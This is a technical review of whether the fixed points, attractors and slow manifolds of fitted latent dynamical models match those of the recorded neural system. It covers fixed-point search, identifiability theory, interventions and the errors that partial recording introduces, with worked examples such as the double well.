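# Whether fixed points of fitted latent dynamical models reflect the system that produced the data

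## What a fixed point of a fitted model is

A latent dynamical model describes many signals recorded at the same time, such as the firing of a hundred neurons, with a usually smaller set of hidden variables that change over time according to a rule. Researchers fit such models to recordings from brains and to the internal activity of artificial networks. A fixed point is a state at which the rule produces no change, so a system in that state stays there as long as its input is constant. In several long-standing theories of neural computation, a memory is a fixed point that activity returns to after a disturbance, and a decision happens when activity settles into one of two such points.

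Nobody can directly observe the rule that governs a living circuit's activity, so neuroscientists fit a model to that activity and look for the model's fixed points. Whether the circuit also has those fixed points depends a good deal on what it means for a circuit to have one.

### State, rule and readout

The state x(t) is a list of numbers, the values of the hidden variables at time t. A rule f gives the next state from the present state and the input u(t), and a readout g turns the state into a prediction y(t) of the recorded signals:

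x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), y(t) = g(x(t)).

The input is whatever reaches the system from outside, whether a stimulus or signals from other brain areas. With neurons, the readout usually gives firing rates, and the model treats the recorded spikes as random draws at those rates. Fitting means adjusting f and g, and sometimes an estimate of u, until the predictions resemble the recording. Reconstruction means how closely the predictions match the recorded activity, including activity held back from the fitting.

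The simplest case is linear. The review *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* writes it as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t) + d, where A, B and C are matrices and d is a constant offset. Many current models replace A with a recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose units feed back onto one another. Durstewitz, Koppe and Thurm (2023) explain in *Reconstructing Computational Dynamics from Neural Measurements with Recurrent Neural Networks* that these networks are attractive because they can in principle approximate any dynamical system, whereas a linear model cannot have several separate stable states.

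### The double well

One equation in a single variable is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. It runs in continuous time, so it gives the speed of x instead of its next value:

dx/dt = x − x³.

The speed is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1, so these are the fixed points. Between 0 and 1 the speed is positive, so x rises towards 1. Above 1 it is negative, so x falls back towards 1. The motion around −1 is the mirror image. A ball in thick syrup would move like this over a landscape with two valleys, which is why the system is called a double well. Every start above 0 ends at 1, and every start below 0 ends at −1. These two sets of starting states are the basins of attraction, and the fixed point at 0 is the border between them. The speeds and directions at all states make up the flow field.

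The slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 3x², which is −2 at x = −1 and x = 1, and 1 at x = 0. A small deviation from −1 or 1 therefore shrinks as e^(−2t), with a time constant of half a time unit, the time it takes to lose about 63% of its size. A small deviation from 0 grows as e^t. The fixed points at −1 and 1 are therefore stable, and the one at 0 is unstable.

With many variables, the slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, and its eigenvalues give the rates of growth or decay along particular directions. A negative real part means decay, with a time constant of −1 divided by that real part. A nonzero imaginary part means the state rotates as it decays or grows. A saddle is a fixed point with some stable and some unstable directions. In a model that moves in discrete steps of length Δ, deviations shrink when the eigenvalue λ has magnitude below 1, and the time constant is −Δ/ln|λ|.

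These slopes describe only a linear approximation. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies relying on it with the Hartman–Grobman theorem. By this theorem, the full system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation close to a fixed point, as long as no eigenvalue is exactly on the border between growth and decay.

A line attractor lies on that border. Take dx₁/dt = 0 and dx₂/dt = −x₂. Every point with x₂ = 0 is a fixed point, with eigenvalues 0 and −1, so the state decays onto this line while x₁ keeps its initial value. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) illustrates the standard biological example, the control of gaze. Command bursts of about 100 milliseconds move the eyes, and certain neurons then hold a steady firing rate that depends on where the eyes came to rest.

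No real circuit will have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so whether to call one a line attractor depends on its time constant. If the stored value decays with a time constant of 20 seconds, it loses about a tenth over a two-second trial, and most people would accept the description. With a time constant of 2 seconds it loses 63%, and they would not. In a model with 10-millisecond steps, these time constants correspond to eigenvalues of 0.9995 and 0.995, so a fitting error of about half a percent is enough to mistake one for the other.

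Fixed points also depend on the input, so any statement about a circuit's fixed points is incomplete unless it includes the input. For example, adding a constant input u to the double well gives dx/dt = x − x³ + u. As u rises from zero, the fixed points that began at −1 and 0 move towards each other, merge at u ≈ 0.385 and vanish, leaving only the one on the right.

### How researchers find fixed points

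Researchers can't use algebra to find the fixed points of a network with several hundred units, so they search by computer, mostly with a method from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). The method defines q(x) = ½|F(x)|², where F(x) is the velocity at state x. This is half the squared speed, which is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. An optimisation routine starts from many different states and changes each one to lower q. It can find saddles as well as stable and fully unstable fixed points, whereas running the network forwards would reveal only the stable ones and running it backwards only the fully unstable ones. The starting states normally come from the network's ordinary operation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 of them, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026)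 used six for each rhythm. The procedure is not guaranteed to find every fixed point.

The routine never reaches exactly zero, so the user has to choose a cutoff, and a loose one will let in states that merely move slowly. In the double well with u = 0.39, for example, the left-hand fixed points have just vanished, but the speed near x = −0.58 is still only 0.005, so q is about 10⁻⁵. A search that accepts anything below 10⁻⁴, the cutoff Sussillo and Barak used to collect slow points in one of their tasks, would return this state, even though a system that starts at −1 moves past it in about 30 time units and continues to the right. Sussillo and Barak call such a leftover minimum of speed a ghost.

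Published cutoffs vary. The rhythm-switching study accepts a point when q is below 10⁻¹⁰, and *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) when it is below 10⁻⁸. These numbers are hard to compare because, in a network that moves in steps, q measures displacement per step, so a shorter step makes q smaller. If the tilted double well is simulated in steps of 0.01 time units, the squared displacement at the creeping state is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the 10⁻⁸ cutoff even though the equation has not changed. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranked about 1,000 slow points by speed and analysed the stability of the slowest 100, but ranking alone does not limit how fast the selected points can be.

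Researchers often include slow points deliberately, with good reason. Few tasks need an infinite memory, as Sussillo and Barak observe, and noise may make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one. They trained a network to report the average of the last two input pulses, and it stored the two values on a sheet of slow points that contained only two exact fixed points. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "true" fixed points, where the flow is exactly zero, from "functional" ones, where it is slow enough to look stable over the times that matter for behaviour. No recording of a brain could establish that the flow is exactly zero, so claims about fixed points in a brain are claims about functional ones and should state a timescale.

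### The network as object and the network as model

The search method was developed for task-trained networks, which are trained to perform a task rather than to fit recordings. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each bit has its own input line, and the latest pulse on that line sets the bit to +1 or −1. They ran the search from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the rest are saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network uses a saddle to switch memories, they varied the size of the input pulse. At intermediate sizes, the activity passed closer and closer to the saddle.

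Here the network is itself the object of study. Its weights and inputs are all known, so anyone can check a proposed fixed point by starting the network there and running it. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such networks are often hard to understand even when every parameter is known, but a fixed point that passes a careful check is a property of the network itself.

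A data-driven model, which learns to reproduce recorded activity, can go through the same search and yield the same kind of list. The list describes the model. To say that it describes the recorded circuit takes another inference, and a good fit does not supply it. Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, warns that sparsely sampled data can be consistent with a variety of dynamical processes. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, make the corresponding point about fitting: since different mechanisms can produce the same activity, excellent reconstruction is no guarantee that the dynamics match. (Someone who offers a task-trained network as a hypothesis about the brain makes an inference too, but from a shared task and not from shared activity.)

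### What "reflects the system" can mean

The statement that a model's fixed points reflect the recorded system can mean at least five different claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using an example in which the recorded system is the double well and y = x, so the hidden variable is observed directly.

| Claim | A fitted model that gets it wrong | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
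| The fixed point exists | It has a fixed point at 0.5, where the true speed is 0.375 | Under the same input, activity passes through the corresponding state without slowing down |
| The number and stability of fixed points agree | It has a third stable state, at 0 | One side has a fixed point that the other lacks, or deviations grow in the system where they shrink in the model |
| The eigenvalues agree | It follows dx/dt = (x − x³)/4, with the right fixed points but everything four times too slow | Small deviations decay, grow or rotate at a different rate |
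| The arrangement of basins agrees | It puts the border between the basins at 0.3 | From some starting state, such as 0.2, system and model settle in different places |
| The mechanism agrees | It has the right equation, but attributes the term +x to the recorded cells when it comes from a loop through another area | An intervention has different effects: silencing the other area leaves dx/dt = −x³, with a single resting state at 0 |

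A fixed point that fails the first test, with no counterpart in the recorded system, is a spurious fixed point.

The test is hard to apply because activity that never comes near a fixed point does not rule that point out. An unstable fixed point drives activity away, so activity may never visit it even when it is real. The rows also do not strictly imply one another, since the model that runs four times too slowly has correct basins but wrong eigenvalues. Agreement about basins counts as the stronger claim because basins concern the whole state space, while eigenvalues concern only the immediate surroundings of a few points. The last step is also large, because agreement about the attractor does not settle the mechanism. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports that animals that perform equally well can use the same kind of line attractor in different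 ways.

Outside a toy example, the positions of fixed points should not be compared directly, because the hidden axes of a fitted model are arbitrary. Smoothly stretching or bending the axes, and adjusting f and g to compensate, changes the coordinates of the fixed points but not the recording the model predicts. The number of fixed points, their stability and their eigenvalues stay the same, so a comparison has to use those.

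### Where a wrong fixed point can come from

Five sources of error can give the fitted model a fixed point that the system lacks, remove one that the system has, or give a fixed point the wrong properties. A longer recording under the same conditions does little to reduce the first three.

- Model class: the rules that the model can express may exclude the true one, as a linear rule excludes the double well, or favour features that the system lacks.
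- Unrecorded units: neurons outside the recording take part in the dynamics, and the fit has to explain their influence in some other way.
- Unknown inputs: the fit may mistake the effect of an input for the circuit's own dynamics, or explain those dynamics away as input, which the *Toolkit* paper by Versteeg and colleagues terms dynamical misattribution.
- Unvisited regions: where activity never went, the flow field comes from assumptions, such as the overall contraction that Zhao and Park build into their model to restrain its extrapolation.
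- Training and model selection: the length of training, the random initial weights and the habit of keeping the model with the best reconstruction can all change which fixed points appear.

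## What theory says the data can determine

Suppose a model predicts an unlimited recording exactly. Other models may predict it equally well, and identifiability theory describes how much those models can differ from one another and from the recorded system. Some of the differences are only changes of coordinates, and a short derivation shows why these preserve fixed points.

### Changes of coordinates

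Take a system with state x, rule f and readout g, and relabel its states by z = h(x), where h is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The relabelled system has the rule f̂(z) = h(f(h⁻¹(z))) and the readout g(h⁻¹(z)), so it produces the same recording. If x* is a fixed point of f, then

f̂(h(x*)) = h(f(x*)) = h(x*),

so h(x*) is a fixed point of f̂. The same argument with h⁻¹ runs in the other direction, so relabelling neither adds nor removes fixed points. Now write J for the Jacobian of f at x* and H for the matrix of slopes of h there. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f̂ at the matching point is

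Ĵ = HJH⁻¹.

J and Ĵ are similar matrices, so they have the same eigenvalues, because det(HJH⁻¹ − λI) = det(H(J − λI)H⁻¹) = det(J − λI). The two fixed points therefore have the same stability, rotation and time constants. h also maps basins onto basins, because it maps whole trajectories onto whole trajectories.

In the double well, for example, z = eˣ turns dx/dt = x − x³ into dz/dt = z(ln z − (ln z)³). The fixed points move from −1, 0 and 1 to about 0.37, 1 and 2.72, but the slopes at those points are still −2, 1 and −2.

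Eigenvalues are independent of the coordinates only at fixed points. At x = 0.5, where the double-well system is moving, the slope is 0.25 in the old coordinate and 0.625 in the new one. The speed also changes by a factor of eˣ. Eigenvalues at slow points are therefore only approximately independent of the coordinates, and a cutoff on q is not even approximately independent of them.

The map between two systems must also be smooth in both directions to guarantee that their time constants match. The map z = x|x| is continuous and invertible, but its inverse is infinitely steep at 0. This map turns dx/dt = −x into dz/dt = −2z, which halves the time constant. A comparison that only shows a continuous match between the trajectories of two systems can therefore confirm the number of fixed points and their stability, but not their time constants.

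Two models with identical predictions often differ only by a harmless change of coordinates h. Suppose that neither model has noise and that both readouts are injective, meaning that different states always give different activity. Identical predictions mean that ĝ(z(t)) = g(x(t)) at every moment, so z(t) = h(x(t)), where h(x) = ĝ⁻¹(g(x)). Since the same h holds at successive moments, f̂(z) must equal h(f(h⁻¹(z))) at every state z the data visited. This argument doesn't apply when the readout hides part of the state, or to fixed points that lie where the data never went.

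### Dimensions that the readout hides

Adding a second variable w that doesn't affect the readout y = x can change the number of fixed points in the double well without changing the predicted recording. The enlarged model has nine fixed points instead of three if dw/dt = w − w³, and none if dw/dt = 1, because w then never stops growing.

An idle variable like this is easy to spot, but the extra variable can also do real work. Consider

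dx/dt = w, dw/dt = (1 − 3x²)w, y = x.

If w starts at x − x³, it stays equal to x − x³, because both quantities change at the rate (1 − 3x²)w. So x moves exactly as it does in the double well. But every state with w = 0 is a fixed point, whatever x is, with eigenvalues 0 and 1 − 3x². The second eigenvalue is negative when x is above 0.58 or below −0.58. A fixed-point search on this model would therefore find two stretches of line attractor, although the double well has two isolated stable states. Many models estimate the starting state of each trial from the data, so fitting can set the starting value of w to x − x³.

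Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, argue that when changes in the latent state need not affect the predicted activity, fitting encourages a model to add latent activity that has no counterpart in the circuit, because doing so can improve accuracy. They propose an approximately injective readout, which pads the latent state with zeros until there is one entry per neuron, then warps the result in 20 small steps that a reverse pass can approximately undo. Any extra latent activity then appears in the predicted firing, which worsens the fit if the data contain no matching activity.

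An injective readout doesn't rule out the false fixed points in the example above. Suppose two signals are recorded, y₁ = x and y₂ = w − x + x³. This readout is injective, and y₂ stays at zero as long as w = x − x³. The model perfectly fits a recording in which the second signal is always zero, and it still has its line of fixed points. The recorded signals now determine w, but the false fixed points lie off the curve that the activity follows, where there is no data.

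### Data from one well

Suppose that every recorded trial of the double well stays within 0.05 of the fixed point at 1. With e = x − 1 for the deviation, the true speed is −2e − 3e² − e³. Fits of increasing degree then give:

| Fitted rule | Fixed points, as values of x |
|---|---|
| dx/dt = −2e, which is −2(x − 1) | 1 |
| dx/dt = −2e − 3e² | 1 and 1/3 |
| dx/dt = −2e − 3e² − e³ | 1, 0 and −1 |

The linear rule's speed is wrong by at most 8% over the recorded range, an error that a little noise would hide. The rule has the fixed point at 1, with the correct eigenvalue of −2, but lacks the other two. It predicts that a state starting at −0.5 will go to 1, whereas in the double well that state goes to −1. The quadratic rule puts the edge of the basin at 1/3 instead of 0, and under it, states that start below 1/3 go to minus infinity. The cubic rule is correct everywhere, but only because the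 true rule is a cubic.

In a more flexible class, data from the right-hand well do not constrain the other side at all. For example, the rule can be x − x³ for x ≥ 0 and x − kx³ for x < 0, where k is any number. The two pieces join smoothly at 0, so every such rule perfectly fits data from the right-hand well. The left-hand well is at −1/√k if k is positive and does not exist if k is zero or negative.

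Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. They call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the class that makes no error in the basins covered by the data also makes none in the other basins. Their positive theorem covers rules that are weighted sums of terms from a fixed library, such as powers of x. If the library contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin can be enough to make the problem strictly learnable, unless that trajectory satisfies an equation built from the library's terms. For example, x₁² + x₂² − 1 is zero everywhere on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, so adding any multiple of it to the rule does not affect the fit to a trajectory on that circle.

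The negative theorem covers all continuously differentiable rules, an idealisation of what a large recurrent network can approximate. If the system has several attractors and the data come from only some of their basins, infinitely many of these rules fit the data perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. This holds for any training loss and any amount of data from the same basins.

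In practice, training tends to produce a model with too few attractors. Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, which is a double well with inertia. The models failed to recover the other attractor, although the same architectures learned both basins when they had data from both. This is partly because the recurrent networks started with a single stable state when given the small initial weights that researchers normally use, and networks with larger initial weights were almost impossible to train. Networks that had already learned both basins also lost the second one when training continued on data from the first alone, and their error in the second basin rose about 20-fold. A fitted model with only one fixed point is therefore very weak evidence against a second if the data stayed near the first.

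In linear systems, the data can leave the dynamics undetermined along certain directions rather than in certain regions. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) analyses dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where all n variables are observed without noise. The state stays within the subspace spanned by the starting state, the directions in which the input pushes, and the results of repeatedly multiplying these by A. If this subspace has k dimensions, an experiment with sufficiently varied input determines B and how A acts within the subspace, but leaves n(n − k) degrees of freedom in A undetermined.

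If the activity of n neurons fills only k dimensions, the data fix k eigenvalues and the remaining n − k can take any values. With 100 neurons and ten dimensions, for example, 90 eigenvalues are free. Setting one of these to zero creates a line of fixed points. Fitting software will return one of the systems consistent with the data, and Ulusarslan and colleagues warn that it often gives no sign that there are others. This is a good reason to fit a model with few latent variables and to make no claims about the directions it leaves out.

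### What unlimited noisy data determine

When random disturbances, known as process noise, act on the state itself, the fixed points can depend on the choice of coordinates. The rule f now gives the average next state, and a curved change of coordinates does not preserve averages. If the double well has noise of strength σ, changing to z = eˣ turns the average drift into z(ln z − (ln z)³ + σ²/2), as though the system received a constant input of σ²/2. With σ = 0.2 that input is 0.02 and the fixed points hardly move, but with σ = 0.9 it is about 0.4, which is enough to remove two of the three. For a noisy system, one would therefore like to rule out curved changes of coordinates.

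A theorem by Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, does this under the following assumptions:

- The readout g is injective and continuously differentiable, with a continuously differentiable inverse on the activity it can produce. The rule f is continuously differentiable.
- The next state is f(x) plus Gaussian noise with mean zero. The noise has the same covariance Q at every state and acts in every direction.
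- At one state or more, the Jacobian of f is invertible.
- Measurement noise never blurs two different distributions of noiseless activity into one. Gaussian measurement noise and Poisson spiking both satisfy this.

If two models with the same number of latent variables meet these conditions and predict the same distribution of recordings, their states x and z are related by z = Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. This map is affine, so it can stretch, rotate, shear and shift the state space but cannot bend it.

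The proof starts from a smooth map h between the two models' latent states, which exists because both readouts are injective. For each model, we differentiate the log probability of moving from x to x′ once with respect to x and once with respect to x′. With Gaussian noise, the result is Q⁻¹J(x), which does not depend on x′. When the same transition is described using the other model, the result includes the derivative of h at x′ as a factor. That derivative must therefore also be the same for every x′, so h is affine. Intuitively, a curved map would turn noise of constant size into noise whose size varies from place to place, which would violate the second assumption.

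An affine map does preserve averages, so the two rules satisfy

f̂(Mx + c) = Mf(x) + c.

If x is a fixed point of f, then Mx + c is a fixed point of f̂. Differentiating the relation between f and f̂ gives Ĵ(Mx + c) = MJ(x)M⁻¹. The data therefore determine the number of fixed points, their stability, their eigenvalues and the arrangement of the basins, without any interventions. The Jacobians are now similar at every state, so eigenvalues at slow points are comparable too. Because the map x ↦ Mx + c is affine, it also keeps a straight line attractor straight.

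This strong result depends on strong assumptions. The theorem does not apply if a circuit's process noise grows with its activity, if inputs are unknown, or if unrecorded neurons make the readout many-to-one. Unrecorded neurons also bias the fitted eigenvalues.

The most optimistic assumption is unlimited data. Gaussian noise gives every state some chance of occurring, so an unlimited recording would visit every region. In a real recording, the chance of reaching some regions can be far too small to matter. If noise in the double well makes x vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, Kramers' formula, the usual estimate of how long noise takes to push a state over a barrier, gives about 1.2 million time units between switches of side. One expected crossing would take nearly three days of continuous recording if the time constant at the bottom of the well is 100 milliseconds. Tolle and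 colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, identification holds only where the training trajectories go.

### What interventions add

The paper's second theorem adds "hard interventions", which cut one or more latent variables off from their own past and set them to a known input plus noise. The theorem starts from two models related by z = Mx + c and assumes that every state can occur both with and without each intervention. The entry of M that links variable i of one model to variable j of the other must then be zero if any intervention sets one of these variables but not the other.

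The unordered pairs condition requires that, for every pair of latent variables, some intervention holds exactly one of them. When it is met, only one nonzero entry remains in each row, and the latent variables are determined up to their order, scales and zero points. This is equivalent to each variable having a different pattern of being held or free across the interventions, so three well-chosen interventions can be enough to separate up to eight variables.

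None of this is needed to count fixed points or measure their eigenvalues, since any invertible M preserves their number and eigenvalues. The second theorem is relevant to mechanism because it shows which latent variable an intervention acts on and lets the model predict the effects of untried combinations of interventions.

Interventions also push the state to places it would not otherwise visit, and this second effect matters much more here. Tolle and colleagues illustrate the need for interventions with a nonlinear model that, without them, fails to recover the transitions between two attractors. They count this as an error of identification. But their first theorem implies that the symmetries that remain without interventions cannot remove an attractor or a transition. The failure more likely comes from a lack of data between the attractors or from imperfect fitting.

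The theorems extend *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models* (Nejatbakhsh and Wang, 2025), which proved the same kind of result for a linear rule. That paper assumed a continuous, injective and piecewise linear readout and, loosely, that each latent variable depends on at least one variable from the previous step. A linear rule has either one fixed point or a continuous line, plane or larger space of them, so assuming a linear rule already excludes two separate stable states. The eigenvalues are then the only interesting thing left to learn about fixed points.

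Other work requires neither interventions nor Gaussian noise. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) studies rules of the form z(t) = f(z(t−1), s(t)), where s is process noise with one component for each latent variable. The components must be independent of one another, and their distribution must vary enough with another quantity, which can be an observed label, such as the weather around a drone, or the previous value of the noise. The readout must be injective, and the present noise must be recoverable from the present and previous states. Under these conditions, the data determine the states, the noise and the rule up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each component.

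If those transformations are smooth, they preserve the eigenvalues. But defining a fixed point requires holding the noise at a constant value, and the theorem does not determine which value means "no disturbance". Suppose the rule is the double well plus s, and the fitted noise is shifted by 0.5. Setting the fitted noise to zero then gives the double well a constant input of 0.5, which removes two of its three fixed points.

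Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-iLaD*, replace the predefined label with a few example recordings made under the same conditions. They also point out that most identifiability theorems concern the latent states, not the rule, and that the recent exception for systems whose rule varies between environments is by Hızlı and colleagues. Identifying the rule hardly matters for reconstruction, because the model can infer the states from the recording, but forecasts and fixed points depend on it.

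### Systems outside the model class

All these theorems compare models that predict the data exactly. If the true system lies outside the model class, no model in the class can do this, so the theorems do not apply, even though fitting still returns a model.

Suppose trials of the noisy double well end up equally often in each well, and we fit the linear rule dx/dt = ax + b to the settled activity. Then b = 0 by symmetry, and with enough data least squares gives a = −σ²/(2⟨x²⟩), where ⟨x²⟩ is the average of x². This is negative for any amount of noise, so the fitted model has a single stable fixed point at 0, where the double well has its unstable one. With σ = 0.2, a is about −0.02, which gives a time constant of 50 time units, a hundred times longer than the true time constant in either well. On trials much shorter than 50 time units, the fit would look like a line attractor. Tolle and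 colleagues also got a single fixed point when they fitted a linear model to a simulated bistable system, even though the data included interventions.

A richer model class reduces this error, but it also enlarges the set of models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere. Göring and colleagues note that a library that fails even on the training data is probably missing important terms. A library can also lack important terms without failing on the training data, as with the linear fit to the right-hand well, which showed no visible error.

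### Line attractors and slow manifolds

If no eigenvalue of a fixed point lies on the border between growth and decay, a slight error in the rule moves the point slightly and does not change its stability. But an error of any size, however small, can destroy a line attractor. In the earlier example, dx₁/dt = 0 and dx₂/dt = −x₂, suppose the first equation gains a small term, with ε > 0. Adding ε leaves no fixed points, adding −εx₁ leaves one, adding ε(x₁ − x₁³) leaves three, and adding ε sin(x₁) leaves infinitely many, alternately stable and unstable.

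Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other. With an adjustable strength of inhibition v, it reads

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − vx₂]₊, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − vx₁]₊,

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. When v = 1, every pair of non-negative values with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point, with eigenvalues 0 and −2. While both units are active, the eigenvalue along the line is v − 1. At v = 1.01, the midpoint becomes a saddle and the only stable states are the two ends, where one unit silences the other. At v = 0.99, the midpoint is the only fixed point left, and it is stable. An error of 1% in one parameter thus decides whether the fitted model looks like a two-way switch or a leaky memory, and an error of one in a million would do the same.

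When a model is fitted to a circuit with a ring or line attractor, the number of fixed points in the fit depends more on the kind of error than on its size. Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of direction, in which a ring of fixed points stores the heading. The changes left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, and the number depended on the direction of the change in weights but stayed the same over a range of sizes. Every fit contains some error, so two good fits to such a circuit will usually have different numbers of fixed points, and neither will have the continuous set found in the circuit.

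The shape of the attractor is much more robust. Fenichel's theorem, which Ságodi and colleagues apply to this problem, implies that if a bounded continuum of fixed points attracts nearby states at a definite rate, a small enough smooth change to the dynamics replaces it with a nearby curve or surface of the same shape. Activity still converges quickly to this curve or surface, called a slow manifold, and then drifts along it at a speed proportional to the size of the change. The isolated fixed points lie on the slow manifold, and their number depends on the details of the drift.

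Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the speed along a slow manifold never exceeds η, some change to the rule of size at most η turns it into an exact continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far a model is from an exact continuous attractor. It also limits the memory's average error after a time t to at most t times the top speed. For example, if an angle stored on a ring drifts at no more than 0.01 radians per second, it moves by at most about one degree over a two-second delay.

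Fitted models are therefore easier to compare by the dimension and shape of their slow manifolds, the drift along them and the rate at which they attract nearby states. Because raw speeds depend on the latent coordinates, drift should be measured as the rate of change of the stored quantity, for example in degrees per second. A slow manifold can still be an artefact, as it was in the linear fit to two wells, so the data still need to cover the relevant parts of state space.

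Individual fixed points matter again when memories must last a long time. Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks to keep track of an angle and found a slow manifold of the appropriate shape in all of them, usually a ring whose number of fixed points varied between networks. Each stored angle eventually drifts to the next stable point along its path, so a ring with six stable points ends up storing only six angles. Networks that did equally well over the trained duration could therefore perform differently later.

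## Circuits recorded only in part

The theorem by Tolle and colleagues assumes that different latent states always produce different recorded activity. An experiment that records 25 neurons out of 500 breaks this assumption, because the other 475 can change while the 25 stay the same. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects fitted dynamics. They simulated circuits with known weights (the teachers), recorded a fraction of the units, and fitted a second model (the student) to the recording. The fitting conditions were more favorable than in any real experiment, because the input was either fully known or pure noise.

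### Two circuits that keep a running total

An integrator is a circuit that adds up its input over time and remembers the total. Qian and colleagues built two of them, both with 500 units that follow

τ dz/dt = −z + Bz + bu.

Here z is the activity of the units, B the matrix of connection weights, u the input, b the strengths with which the input reaches each unit, and τ the time constant of a unit on its own. A pattern of activity that belongs to an eigenvalue λ of B decays with time constant τ/(1 − λ), where λ stands for the real part if the eigenvalue is complex. An eigenvalue of 1 therefore means that the pattern never decays, and an eigenvalue of 0 means that it decays as fast as an isolated unit. (The Jacobian is (B − I)/τ, so its eigenvalues in these two cases are 0 and −1/τ.)

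The first integrator is an approximate line attractor. One pattern of activity excites itself almost strongly enough to last forever, with an eigenvalue of 0.999 and a time constant of 1,000τ. All the other eigenvalues are 0.2, so the other patterns decay with a time constant of 1.25τ.

The second is a feedforward chain, a mechanism Goldman proposed in *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009). Each stage passes its activity to the next and loses it within about τ. A signal takes about 500τ to travel through 500 stages, so the chain can hold a memory for roughly that long. No stage feeds back to an earlier one, so every eigenvalue of B is 0. Qian and colleagues made each stage a random pattern across all 500 neurons rather than a single neuron, so looking at individual cells doesn't reveal the order of the chain. They also connected every stage directly to the last one to make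 the activity approximately low-dimensional, as it was in the line attractor.

They then recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit for 50τ and fitted a five-dimensional linear latent model to each recording, giving the model the true input. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well.

To decide whether a fit is a line attractor, Qian and colleagues used a score from Nair and colleagues (2023), who reported a line attractor in the hypothalamus. The line attractor score is

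log₂(τ₁/τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants of the fitted model. A score above 1, meaning that the longest is more than twice the second longest, counts as an approximate line attractor. This is a low bar, and it concerns only the ratio: a model with time constants of 25 and 10 milliseconds would pass.

Both fits scored above 6, meaning that the longest time constant in each was more than 64 times the second longest. The true eigenvalues give a score of 9.6 for the line attractor and 0 for the chain. The fit to the line attractor thus underestimated a real slow direction, while the fit to the chain showed one that does not exist. The activity recorded from the chain also did not lie along the slowest direction of the true flow field.

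This spurious structure arises because a chain of five stages retains its input for about 5τ, so a model with five latent variables can't reproduce a much longer chain. It can produce a long memory only if it has large eigenvalues.

### How a hidden input comes to look like memory

The fault is easiest to calculate when the only input is noise, equally strong in every unit and independent between units. Let S be the covariance matrix of the teacher's activity once it has settled into a steady state, and let P be the matrix that picks out the recorded units. With unlimited data, the most probable student matrix is

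Â = PBSP′(PSP′ + ρI)⁻¹,

where ′ means transpose and ρ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. This is an ordinary regression. PBSP′ is the covariance between the recurrent input to the recorded units and their activity, and PSP′ is the covariance of that activity with itself. If every unit is recorded and ρ shrinks to zero, the formula reduces to BSS⁻¹ = B, which is the right answer.

Now take a chain of two units, set τ to 1, and record only the second:

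dz₁/dt = −z₁ + noise, dz₂/dt = −z₂ + z₁ + noise.

Choose the noise so that a unit with no input has variance 1. Then z₁ has variance 1. The covariance c of z₁ and z₂ changes at the rate −2c + 1, which is zero when c = 1/2. The variance of z₂ is 1 + c = 3/2. The recurrent input to the recorded unit is z₁, so with ρ = 0 the formula gives

Â = (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.

The true eigenvalue is 0. Adding a third unit at the front of the chain raises the covariance between the last unit and its input to 7/8 and the variance of the last unit to 15/8, so the estimate is 7/15.

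Both results follow from Â = c/(1 + c), which holds when the recorded unit is at the end of such a chain and c is its covariance with the unit that drives it. The fitted time constant τ/(1 − Â) is then (1 + c)τ, which is τ times the variance of the recorded unit. A one-unit student has no upstream units that could produce this much variance, so the fitted model accounts for it with self-excitation. In their slides, Qian and colleagues call this false connection a spurious autapse (an autapse is a synapse from a neuron onto itself).

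Summing the covariances for longer chains gives these values for a single recorded unit:

| Units in the chain | True eigenvalue | Fitted eigenvalue | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | τ |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.5τ |
| 3 | 0 | 7/15 | 1.9τ |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.5τ |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11τ |
| 500 | 0 | 0.96 | 25τ |

For long chains of D units, the fitted time constant is close to 2τ√(D/π), so it grows without limit, in proportion to √D.

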